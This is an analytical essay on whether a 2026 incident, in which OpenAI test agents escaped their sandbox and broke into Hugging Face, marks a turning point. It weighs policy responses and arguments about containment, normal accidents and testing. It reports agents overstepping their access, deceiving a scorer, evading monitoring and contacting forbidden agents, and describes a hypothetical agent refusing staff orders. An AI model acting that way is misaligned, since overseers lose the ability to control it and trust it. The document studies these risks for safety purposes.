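Agreement on what happened helps, but people can act without it. After the flash crash of May 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission approved trading pauses for individual shares in June, more than three months before the official explanation came out. However, a wrong account can leave the real fault in place, as it did after the 1975 reactor accident near Leningrad.

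Only the first and last criteria define a turning point in AI-caused harm. The other three make lasting change more likely, but an event can be a turning point without them.

### Narrative sentences

The last criterion means that a turning point cannot be identified as it happens. The philosopher Arthur Danto explained why in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965). He imagined an Ideal Chronicler, who knows everything that happens at the moment it happens and writes it down at once. In May 1618 the chronicler could record that Protestant nobles in Prague had thrown two of the emperor's governors out of a window, but not that the Thirty Years War had begun, because that description also depends on what happened up to 1648.

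Danto called such descriptions narrative sentences. They refer to two events at different times but describe only the earlier one. The later event makes the sentence true without changing the earlier event. For example, the governors' fall from the window would have been the same if no war had followed.

"This was a turning point" is a narrative sentence, one that describes an event in terms of later events, so nobody can confirm it on the day, however much they know about the incident. The term "precursor" also depends on later events. Early in 1978 the engineer at Babcock & Wilcox could not have known that the stuck valve at Davis-Besse was a precursor of Three Mile Island, because that accident had not yet happened. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that reveals a larger danger in time to act, and whether there is still time may also become clear only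 later.

But the engineer did not need to know any of this. His warning about what the same event could do at full power was a conditional claim, and he could support it with the evidence he had. People investigating a new AI incident can likewise ask what the agents would have done with wider access, or how far they would have got if nobody had noticed for another week, without waiting for historians to describe the event.

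### The smoke experiment

An incident can change institutions only if people act on it, and they may not act even when they can all see the danger. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those who sat with two actors pretending not to care reacted only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real participants, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts these results in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an essay about why people might fail to respond to advanced AI.

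If each of three students had decided independently, with a 75% chance of reporting the smoke, the chance that at least one of them would do so was

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

In fact, somebody reported it in only three of the eight groups (38%). Eight groups is a small sample, but the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of embarrassment. Each tried to look calm while checking whether the others were worried, and saw only people who looked calm. According to Grace's account of the study, Latané and Darley preferred a slightly different explanation, in which people who see others relaxing conclude that the smoke is harmless. The difference matters for getting a group to react, because students who misread the danger needed better information, while embarrassed students needed a socially acceptable reason to leave.

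### The fire alarm argument

Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm provides such a reason. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke coming from under a door, since most alarms are false. People leave anyway because the alarm is common knowledge. Everyone has heard it and knows that everyone else has too, so nobody looks foolish for walking out.

He predicts that artificial general intelligence will have no such alarm. He expects signs that people will always be able to dispute, so those waiting for a clear signal will wait until it is too late. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017), from Yudkowsky's own institute, quotes the essay on the choice this leaves readers: "You can either act despite that, or not act."

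Part of Yudkowsky's evidence is that even inventors can fail to see their own breakthroughs coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky's point is that a breakthrough two years away can look just as distant as one fifty years away. He doesn't claim that experts are always too pessimistic, and examples of the opposite error are easy to find, such as decades of overconfident forecasts about fusion power.

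Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at the forecasting project AI Impacts, replied that fire alarms do not work like this even for fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm also rang, but the people who sat with actors still stayed in the room. In 1979 a fire at a Woolworths store killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had been unwilling to leave before finishing or paying for their meals. Grace is not sure how well the evidence supports the claim that this reluctance led to the deaths.

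She accepts that embarrassment makes people too slow to respond, but sees no reason to think it stops them from responding altogether. She thinks that as evidence accumulates, a few people risk looking foolish by speaking up, which makes it easier for others to do the same. An alarm may help mainly by giving a cautious person something objective to point to. If so, an incident report by independent investigators could be useful even if it convinced nobody on its own, because officials could cite it to justify precautions they already wanted to take.

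One reader commenting on Grace's essay *Beyond fire alarms* accepts that most risks have no alarm and argues that this is the problem, because creating common knowledge takes money and effort and so rarely happens unless somebody has paid for it in advance. A commenter on the forum copy of *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* adds that people respond to fire alarms because schools have drilled them since childhood. Another suggests asking AI researchers beforehand what would alarm them, then returning to them once it has happened. That would at least make it harder to dismiss an event by raising the standard afterwards.

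A 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter helps to explain how Grace's gradual process can succeed or stall. Suppose that six AI companies would each slow down once enough of the others had. The first needs no others, the second needs one, the third two, and so on up to the sixth, which needs five. All six then slow down, one after another. If the second company needed two others instead, only the first would slow down, although the other four were as willing as before. An observer might conclude that nearly the whole industry was indifferent to the danger, so a weak response to a warning is poor evidence of how worried people are.

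### Would warning shots change anything?

Someone who fires a literal warning shot misses on purpose and wants the other side to understand. In the interview with the Institute for Security and Technology, Steven Kelly described such shots as a last-ditch effort before a confrontation escalates. No one plans an AI accident this way, so a mild one may not come first, and people may not understand it if it does.

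Daniel Kokotajlo doubted in 2020 that a convincing warning shot would ever happen. In a forum post asking for plausible scenarios, he defined a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial share of the relevant people much more worried about existential risk from AI. He had in mind more than 20% of those who had been dismissing the risk. His example was an AI system about as clever as a very good politician, which escapes and takes over North Korea before anyone stops it. He thought this unlikely because only systems within a narrow range of ability could do something frightening yet fail to take over the world. Such a system would probably know its own limits and wait, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

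Nate Soares argued in "Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The World Very Much" (2022) that even a clear warning would achieve little. His example was gain-of-function research, in which biologists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. The world had not agreed to ban this research even though a pandemic had just killed millions of people and few companies had money at stake in it. He thought governments would find it much harder to restrict AI, which has enormous economic interests behind it.

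Covid-19 is an imperfect comparison because experts still disagree about whether a laboratory was involved. It therefore fails the criteria of attribution and agreement, and a well-documented AI incident might have more effect. Soares also wrote only two years after the pandemic began. In May 2025, President Donald Trump ordered a pause in federal funding for the most dangerous research of this kind. The response may therefore have been slow rather than absent, although a five-year delay would be a serious problem with AI.

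The events of 2026 count against Kokotajlo's doubt. OpenAI's agents acted before they were strong enough to succeed, and they frightened many people without trying to take over anything. He had imagined a system with ambitious plans of its own, whereas these agents mostly aimed to deceive a scorer. But nobody has measured whether a fifth of the sceptics changed their minds, so it is unclear whether the attack was a warning shot by his definition.

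Soares sounded less certain in 2026 than he had four years earlier. In an Associated Press report carried by WTOP, he said he hoped the attack would wake up the national security community, and that if it did not, the next incident might.

### The July attack against the criteria

The attack on Hugging Face meets the first criterion. OpenAI had asked its agents to exploit software flaws and had switched off some safeguards, which made some kind of incident more likely. But nobody asked the agents to break into another company, and the staff did not expect it. The agents still carried out the attack even if, as critics argue, OpenAI's poor security allowed it.

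The attack was small in scale. Nobody was hurt, and the known damage was mainly compromised machines and credentials that the two companies had to replace.

The attack on Hugging Face was probably not the first time a leading AI developer lost control of a model it was testing, though it was the first such case to become public. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide to agreements between AI companies, describes it as the first confirmed case, but the tests in which Anthropic's models breached three organisations dated back to April. The scale of the cooperation between the roughly 700 agents involved does seem to be new.

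The main facts have been widely accepted at least since late August, when outside investigators published findings that largely confirmed OpenAI's account but corrected it on the agents' motive. People still disagree about what the attack means, but the fourth criterion concerns only what happened.

The remaining criterion is lasting change, which is too soon to judge in early December 2026. At the same stage after Three Mile Island, in August 1979, the President's Commission had not yet reported and the power companies had not yet founded their institute. But we can already check how the main responses are going and whether the attack caused them.

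| Response | Begun before the attack? | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Probably | In committee in the House of Representatives |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, as a draft | Under revision |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Probably | Request to the US government; legal obstacles remain |
| OpenAI's training pauses | No | Over since 1 October |
| White House accord | It extends a voluntary approach from June | In force; first deadline on 31 December |
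| Federal Trade Commission's investigation | Yes, according to Axios | Open |

### Bills in Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful AI systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) presents the attack as the reason for the bill.

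The bill's text makes this doubtful. As Broadband Breakfast itself points out, the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and only systems that a company offers to others. The attack began inside a test, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. Two days is also very little time to draft a law with detailed rules on coverage and daily fines. Lieu and Moran had probably been working on the bill already, and the attack drew attention to it.

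Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January. If it doesn't, somebody will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress, where Democrats control both chambers and Lieu has a senior post. A new version could be extended to cover internal tests.

The sources disagree on when the FRONTIER Act began. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) dates the bill to June, whereas Broadband Breakfast mentions only a draft of a broader bill that month. The House numbers bills in the order they are introduced, so the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) came after the Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) and cannot have been introduced before 23 July. But its drafters were evidently at work before the attack. The bill would require developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that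 poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

On 16 September, a bipartisan group of House members urged their leaders to respond to "these warning shots" before a true catastrophe, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). A week later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that both bills are still in committee.

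The congressional elections in November made new laws more likely, but it is hard to say how much the attack affected the result. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined the two, and many voters dislike data centres for their energy and water use.

In November a group of House members also founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for the caucus to assess the causes of AI failures as they happen and inform Congress. Like CERT, the caucus would give people a place to turn after an incident, although CERT employed engineers who could help fix the problem.

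### The employees' letter

*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that 1,134 employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) on 28 July. The letter asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. By the next day it had 1,171 signatures, including those of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

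The letter appeared only a week after OpenAI's disclosure, but its statement does not mention the attack. It argues that AI systems may soon do AI research themselves, and that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. An appeal with so many signatures from rival companies also takes time to organise.

The statement is nevertheless the closest thing to Yudkowsky's fire alarm in 2026. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed it because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Employees who had worried in private could now see that their chief scientists worried too. Somebody had to organise this, as Grace's critic said, but it did not require an indisputable sign, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument.

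The attack did influence Amodei's call for the industry to slow down. In his essay of 12 September, he cited it as evidence that existing safeguards are insufficient, according to Holland & Knight. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX supported him the same day. Acting on the call is harder, because US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output or slow innovation. Holland & Knight conclude that existing exemptions give only partial protection, so companies that wanted to pace development together might need the government's involvement or a new law.

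### The training pauses

OpenAI's first pause is the clearest effect of the attack. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox.

The second pause followed an incident in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of their sandboxes. The agents discovered previously unknown flaws, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they should not have been able to contact.

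Although the pause lasted only eleven days, it led to changes in practice. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI barred internet access and fixed the flaws its agents had found. OpenAI has also been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents. In October, METR and Redwood Research described further weaknesses from a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had corrected every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

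These changes may last, but they depend on one company's decisions. OpenAI could restore its agents' internet access as easily as it removed it, perhaps under pressure from a competitor that never restricted its agents.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a one-page document in which the companies promise four layers of checks. They will monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to make sure the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee review the results.

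The accord addresses the attack better than the Kill Switch Act does, because it covers training as well as public use and one of its aims is to stop models from gaining access to computer systems in unintended ways. In July, Rumman Chowdhury had called for independent testing because no single firm can foresee every way a system might go wrong, the Los Angeles Times reported. The outside auditors might partly meet this need, although the companies will choose and pay them.

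The accord is voluntary and continues a policy that began before the attack. In June, Trump had signed an order that lets the government examine the most advanced models before release, an arrangement that Crowell & Moring also describe as voluntary. The attack may explain why the companies promised to control unexpected access, but it probably doesn't explain why the government relied on promises.

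CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines. They are to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. The commitments are modest, but outsiders can at least check whether the companies have hired an auditor.

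Self-policing worked for the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains that power companies inspected one another because another accident at any plant could have ruined them all. The NRC supported this system with its power to shut plants down. AI companies may feel similar pressure to police one another, since many people blamed the whole industry for OpenAI's accident, but the accord has no regulator like the NRC to enforce it.

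### The inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, is investigating several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says that pressure from federal agencies increased after the summer's breaches, but Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) says the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. Both could be true if the breaches made an existing investigation more urgent.

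Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force in October to coordinate federal policy. According to Baker Botts, it will consider how existing liability laws might apply to AI companies. Its report on the technology's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days, by about early February. Neither inquiry has yet reached a public conclusion. The President's Commission on Three Mile Island investigated a single accident and published its findings about seven months later. The Force's report will cover AI policy more broadly, so it may contain little about why OpenAI's staff misjudged the alarm in June.

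Historians face the same difficulty with Three Mile Island. Reactor orders in the United States had already fallen from dozens a year to a handful by 1975, before the accident that is often blamed for ending them. The NRC had also begun stationing its own inspectors at plants before the accident, and expanded the programme afterwards. An event that speeds up changes already under way may deserve to be called a turning point if they would otherwise have stalled.

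### An ordinary growing pain?

Some experts see the attack as part of the trial and error that any new technology involves. John Thickstun told the Associated Press that people have carried out cyberattacks for as long as the internet has existed, and that the abilities that let a model attack a system also help it defend one. Hugging Face, for example, used an AI model to analyse the attack.

Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild* gives a popular version of this view. It compares an AI agent to a satnav that is told to reach the airport as fast as possible and plots a route through a playground. In this analogy, the satnav is not malicious and only needs better limits. The article also reassures readers that such incidents usually happen inside controlled test environments, but Hugging Face was outside the test environment and had not agreed to take part.

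The strongest argument for the view is that engineers learn from failures. After the accident at Xerox PARC, Shoch and Hupp added a few checks, and their worms caused no more trouble. If OpenAI's problems are of this kind, incidents should become rarer and milder relative to how much people use agents.

So far there is little sign of this. The repair in early July did not keep OpenAI's agents off the internet. A research model got out again in September, after a summer of security improvements, though OpenAI contained it much sooner. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the investigators of the July attack, told the Los Angeles Times that far more severe incidents might be possible within one to three years. A simple count of incidents could not settle the question, because companies have also begun to look harder for them, so the number might rise even while the agents' behaviour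 improved.

Even if the attack was an ordinary growing pain, it could still become a turning point, because that depends on how people respond rather than on how dangerous the underlying problem is. The accident at Three Mile Island was a turning point for nuclear power, although the cooling water escaped through a stuck valve, an ordinary engineering fault.

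## Whether loss of control can be ruled out in principle

Two arguments that predate the July attack suggest that some failures would escape any check. Mathematicians have proved that no program can predict what every other program will do, and some sociologists believe that certain organisations will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Most responses to the attack, however, depend on better checks catching the next failure in time.

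### The halting problem

It can be very hard to tell whether a computer program will ever finish, even when it is only a few lines long. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes an example based on Goldbach's conjecture, unproved since 1742, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The program checks these even numbers in turn and opens a safe if it finds an exception. Mathematicians have found none below 4 × 10¹⁸, but showing that the safe will stay shut would require proving the conjecture.

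In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will halt. The usual version of the proof supposes the opposite and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose that a program called Checker reads any program and any input, and always predicts correctly whether the program will halt on that input.
2. Someone writes a second program, Contrary. It takes the text of a program and runs Checker to predict whether that program would halt with its own text as input.
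3. If the prediction is "halts", Contrary enters an endless loop. If the prediction is "runs for ever", Contrary stops.
4. Now someone runs Contrary on its own text. If Checker predicts that it will halt, it runs for ever, and if Checker predicts that it will run for ever, it halts.

Checker is wrong in both cases, so it cannot exist. People can still predict whether many particular programs will halt. The proof shows only that no single method works for all programs.

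In the 1980s Fred Cohen, who carried out some of the first experiments with computer viruses, used the same argument to show that no virus detector can be perfect. Suppose that a detector recognises every virus and never flags a harmless program. Cohen described a program that runs the detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector classifies it as harmless, so either classification would be wrong. Antivirus software has still been useful for decades, because its users accept that it will miss some viruses and raise some false alarms.

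*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) extended the argument from infection to harm. It describes a program, HaltHarm, that runs another program in isolation and then harms people if, and only if, that program halts. Anyone who could tell whether any given program harms people could therefore use HaltHarm to solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

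To extend their argument from programs in general to AI, they assume that a superintelligence, a system far more intelligent than any human, could run any program. They conclude that no procedure could reliably block it when it would do harm and let it act otherwise. A theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 gives the same result for any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. They argue from this that people may not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived.

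### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

CSER, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, objects in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that engineers only need to check the program they are about to use, not arbitrary programs, and that they can write it in a way that makes checking easier. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER also sees no reason why even a superhuman AI would have to run arbitrary programs.

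This reply is correct about what the theorem proves. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves accept that approximate methods might reduce the error rate to any level above zero. In the 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, they also point out that people run billions of programs every day without proof that they are safe, but they doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

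A gatekeeper can also avoid the problem by leaving some programs unjudged. Pérez-Acle shows that for a rule such as "never open the safe", watching a program for long enough will reveal any violation, but no method of checking evidence can clear every safe program. A cautious gatekeeper may therefore admit only programs it can prove safe, even though this means rejecting some harmless ones. Linux does this with small programs before running them in its core.

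If programs have a time limit, the gatekeeper can check any program by running it in isolation for the full period. No quicker method can always be right, because a program could run that method on itself and then do the opposite of the prediction.

Such programs seem to be rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30% of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, but tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. These figures exclude programs whose safety he could not determine, and random instructions are a poor model of an AI agent.

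Confinement can limit an agent's actions without predicting them. The bank can enforce its limit on the warehouse agent's payments despite theorems about undecidable programs, because it only has to recognise a large payment when one arrives. But confinement works only against actions that somebody thought to block. Agents used a package server in OpenAI's sandbox to reach the internet, and an agent with no internet access could still harm people by giving them bad advice.

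### Why trained models are harder to check

The advice to write programs that are easy to check is hard to apply to a large AI model, because nobody writes its behaviour line by line. The training process sets billions of numbers, and engineers then have to find out what the trained model does.

The halting problem is not the main obstacle here. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, observe that a neural network performs a fixed amount of computation to produce each output, so it always halts. With inputs of limited length, one could in principle try them all. But a model that reads 1,000 word fragments from a vocabulary of 50,000 has

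50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁶⁹⁹

possible inputs, and current models read far longer texts. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) therefore prefers the word "unverifiable" to "undecidable", because a question with a definite answer may still take too long to settle.

Loss of control is harder still to rule out for an agent, because it runs the model in a loop and each action changes what the model reads next. The loop may never end, so Melo and colleagues recommend a counter that stops the agent after a fixed number of steps. They also propose a filter that checks every output and replaces any it flags as harmful with a harmless one. This would guarantee safety if harmful outputs could be defined exactly, but they acknowledge that defining them is the main difficulty. For example, an order for nine hundred mixers may be routine for one firm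 and a disaster for another.

Trained agents may also resemble the awkward programs in the proofs more than random programs do. In July, OpenAI's agents worked hard to predict how a scorer would judge them. They predicted wrongly, and an agent can be certain of defeating a checker only if it predicts the checker's verdict exactly. But an agent that often guesses right would still make the checker unreliable.

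### Yampolskiy's four kinds of control

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks full control of advanced AI is impossible for another reason, which concerns the people giving the orders. In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), he distinguishes four kinds of control by what a self-driving car might do when a passenger asks it to stop.

| Kind of control | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Explicit | Stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway |
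| Implicit | Stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder |
| Aligned | Guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop |
| Delegated | Waits for no request and stops at a gym, because exercise would do the passenger good |

The passenger has the most control in the first case, but a system that takes orders literally will also carry out foolish or malicious ones. Each later case protects people better from their own mistakes but gives them less say, and in the last case the car decides everything. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement provides both control and safety.

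The trade-off is real, but people can choose different kinds of control for different decisions. A passenger could let the car choose where to stop and still have an emergency brake that works immediately. Yampolskiy would answer that partial safety is not good enough when a single failure could end humanity. He deliberately examines the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and accepts that people can fully control a program that plays noughts and crosses. Today's agents lie between these two, and his argument does not show where control becomes impossible.

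*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) also attributes to him the logical argument that no system can fully obey the order "Disobey my orders", so explicit control over every possible order is impossible. This is true, but the same is true of soldiers, and armies function without that kind of control.

### Normal accidents

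The sociologist Charles Perrow came to a pessimistic conclusion by studying organisations. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island, he argued that two properties together make serious accidents unavoidable in the long run. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system affect each other in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot readily see. Tight coupling means that one event quickly leads to the next, with little time or slack to interrupt the sequence. Perrow placed different kinds of organisation on a grid:

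| | Loose coupling | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple, linear interactions** | Post office | Dam |
| **Complex interactions** | University | Nuclear power plant |

A university can survive many surprises because a cancelled lecture can be rescheduled, but operators in a nuclear plant may have only minutes to understand a combination of faults that nobody has seen before. Perrow thought that complexity requires people on the spot who are free to investigate, whereas tight coupling requires strict central orders that everyone follows at once, so an organisation with both properties would need two incompatible kinds of management.

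Adding safeguards may not help, because each one is another part that can fail or interact with the rest. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a metal plate added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Safeguards can also fail together. Suppose that two monitors each miss one dangerous action in 100. If their failures are independent, both will miss the same action about once in 10,000 dangerous actions. If half of each monitor's misses instead come from a shared weakness, both will miss about one in 200. A company that uses two copies of the same AI model to watch its agents might therefore get much less protection than it expects.

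Perrow's theory gives no rate at which accidents should occur, so a long period without one can't refute it. His starting case, Three Mile Island, also fits the theory imperfectly, because the unheeded memorandum about Davis-Besse suggests that people could have prevented the accident.

### High reliability and nuclear weapons

In the 1980s researchers at Berkeley, including the political scientist Todd La Porte, studied organisations that seemed safer than Perrow's theory would suggest. On American aircraft carriers, young crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck with remarkably few accidents. The officers put safety first, several people watch for the same errors, and even a junior sailor can halt a landing. The psychologist Karl Weick offered an answer to Perrow's dilemma about management. If constant training gives everyone the same assumptions, people can make decisions on the spot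 and still act as a central commander would want.

Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear weapons. He expected the evidence to support the more optimistic theory, because the military had plenty of money, strict discipline and had never started a war by accident. But he found a series of near misses in the archives. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at an air base in Minnesota fired at an intruder, probably a bear, and set off sabotage alarms at other bases. At one base, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm. Pilots there ran to nuclear-armed fighters, believing war had begun, before an officer stopped them.

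In another case, the safeguard was a bomber that circled near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the radar went silent, the bomber's crew could tell commanders whether the cause was a Soviet attack or a technical fault. In 1968 the bomber crashed near the radar while carrying four hydrogen bombs. If it had hit the radar, both would have gone silent together, exactly as in an attack.

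Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained the evidence better. He also found that organisations learned poorly from near misses, partly because people had reasons to hide them or present them as successes. La Porte objected that his group had described how some organisations achieve good records and had never promised that accidents were preventable everywhere. The near misses are ambiguous evidence because something stopped each of them from becoming an accident, and it is hard to tell how much was due to good organisation and how much to luck.

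### AI agents on Perrow's grid

A warehouse agent that waits for a manager's approval resembles a post office, because it follows a short sequence of steps and an order can usually wait until the morning. If it starts delegating work to other agents, it becomes more like a university, because those agents can affect each other through shared tools and data in ways nobody planned. If it can also pay suppliers without approval, it resembles a nuclear plant, because those unplanned effects can lead to a payment before anyone reviews it.

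OpenAI's test in July was clearly complex, since the package server connected agents that were supposed to be isolated. Its coupling was loose at first, because staff could have paused the test for a week without serious harm. The coupling became much tighter once the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, where they gained administrator access within hours.

AI agents can look for new ways to interact, unlike the components in the systems Perrow studied, so a system of agents may become more complex while it is running. People can control coupling more easily than complexity, because they can insert approvals, delays and spending limits even if they cannot foresee every interaction. Competition will probably push them toward tighter coupling, since much of agents' value comes from their speed.

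High reliability research offers less help, because aircraft carrier crews have had decades of practice with equipment that changes slowly. AI models change too fast for anyone to gain such experience. Shared training can make sailors predictable to each other, but nobody has shown that it does the same for a mixed team of people and AI agents.

### Looking for hazards without probabilities

People can search for dangerous interactions without claiming to find them all or estimating how likely they are. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues, treats an accident as a failure of control and not necessarily of any component. Barrett and colleagues applied it to AI in four steps:

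1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each part and what information comes back.
3. For each control action, ask how it could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action.

The third step has four standard prompts. In the warehouse, the manager might fail to pause the agent when she should, pause it when pausing does harm, pause it too late, or restart it too soon. The fourth step is to look for the causes of these failures, such as a delayed sales report or a wrong belief about what the agent can do.

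Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chats and flags bomb threats. In one scenario, the staff order the agent to flag every message containing a certain word. The agent recognises that this would produce too many false alarms and doesn't comply. The staff then force it to comply, which makes a real threat easier to miss. In another scenario, the agent does what its orders require only because its own judgement agrees with them, so its good record doesn't show how it will respond to an order it disagrees with.

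A designer can act on either finding without knowing its probability, for instance by testing new orders on old messages before using them. But the method does not show which of fifty scenarios to address first, and it depends on the imagination of the people using it. Barrett and colleagues state that no hazard analysis can guarantee a complete list. They did not compare STPA with other established methods, although they cite a 2025 study by Simon Mylius in which STPA found causes that less structured analysis could miss.

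Their list of causes covers only a human controller and a system in normal operation. It leaves out agents that work together and interference from other systems, both of which were essential to the attack on Hugging Face. A larger diagram could have included them, but only if someone had thought of the package server as a channel between agents.

The diagram also needs regular revision. Leveson found that controls often weaken gradually, because people become complacent when nothing goes wrong or keep relying on an outdated picture of the system. Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend regular audits, which can reveal weakened controls before an accident. They add that drawing the diagram could be useful even for a system that nobody can control, because designers who failed to draw an adequate control structure would have a reason not to build the system.

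## What tests and monitoring can show in advance

A hazard analysis can list the ways people might lose control of an AI system, but it doesn't show how close a given system is to any of them. Developers try to find that out by testing models before release and monitoring them afterwards.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for active loss of control. The system must have capabilities that let it undermine control, such as disabling oversight or hiding harmful behaviour. It must also have a propensity to use them that way. And people must deploy it where it has, or can gain, the access and opportunity to cause harm. Because all three are necessary, reliable evidence that one of them is absent would be enough to rule out active loss of control. The first edition of the report, published in 2025, listed only the first two as key requirements.

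### Measuring the three conditions

Capability tests are better at showing that a system can do something than that it can't, because a system that has the capability may still fail if the testers give it poor instructions or it doesn't try.

In February 2026, the second edition judged that current systems lacked the autonomy that loss of control would require. The attack on Hugging Face in July showed that such a judgement can go out of date within months. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed roughly 17,600 actions that the agents took over four and a half days, with no person directing them. OpenAI disclosed that earlier models had met the same obstacle in the sandbox and given up. A group of agents can now pursue a goal for days without help, though the July agents depended on computers that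 OpenAI could have switched off. The February judgement may still have been right about the systems of that time.

Measuring a propensity takes many runs, because the question is how often a system does something. After the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six that had led to break-ins at real organisations, or about 1 in 23,500. If such runs occurred at random, the chance that a test of 1,000 runs would contain none of them is

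(1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 96%

To be 95% confident that a behaviour occurs in less than a share *p* of runs, testers need about 3/*p* runs in which it never occurs. For a share of 1 in 10,000, that means 30,000 runs. Even those would prove little if the tests were run in the wrong setting. Anthropic's six runs had live internet access by mistake, and a million runs in a properly closed environment might have contained no break-ins.

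Measuring the deployment condition means finding out what a system can reach, and testers have to try the connections themselves to do this. People decide what access a system gets, but a list of permissions records only what they meant to allow. In Anthropic's tests, the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration connected them anyway. Testing the connections would still miss any access that the system later gained on its own.

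### Nineteen studies of eight properties

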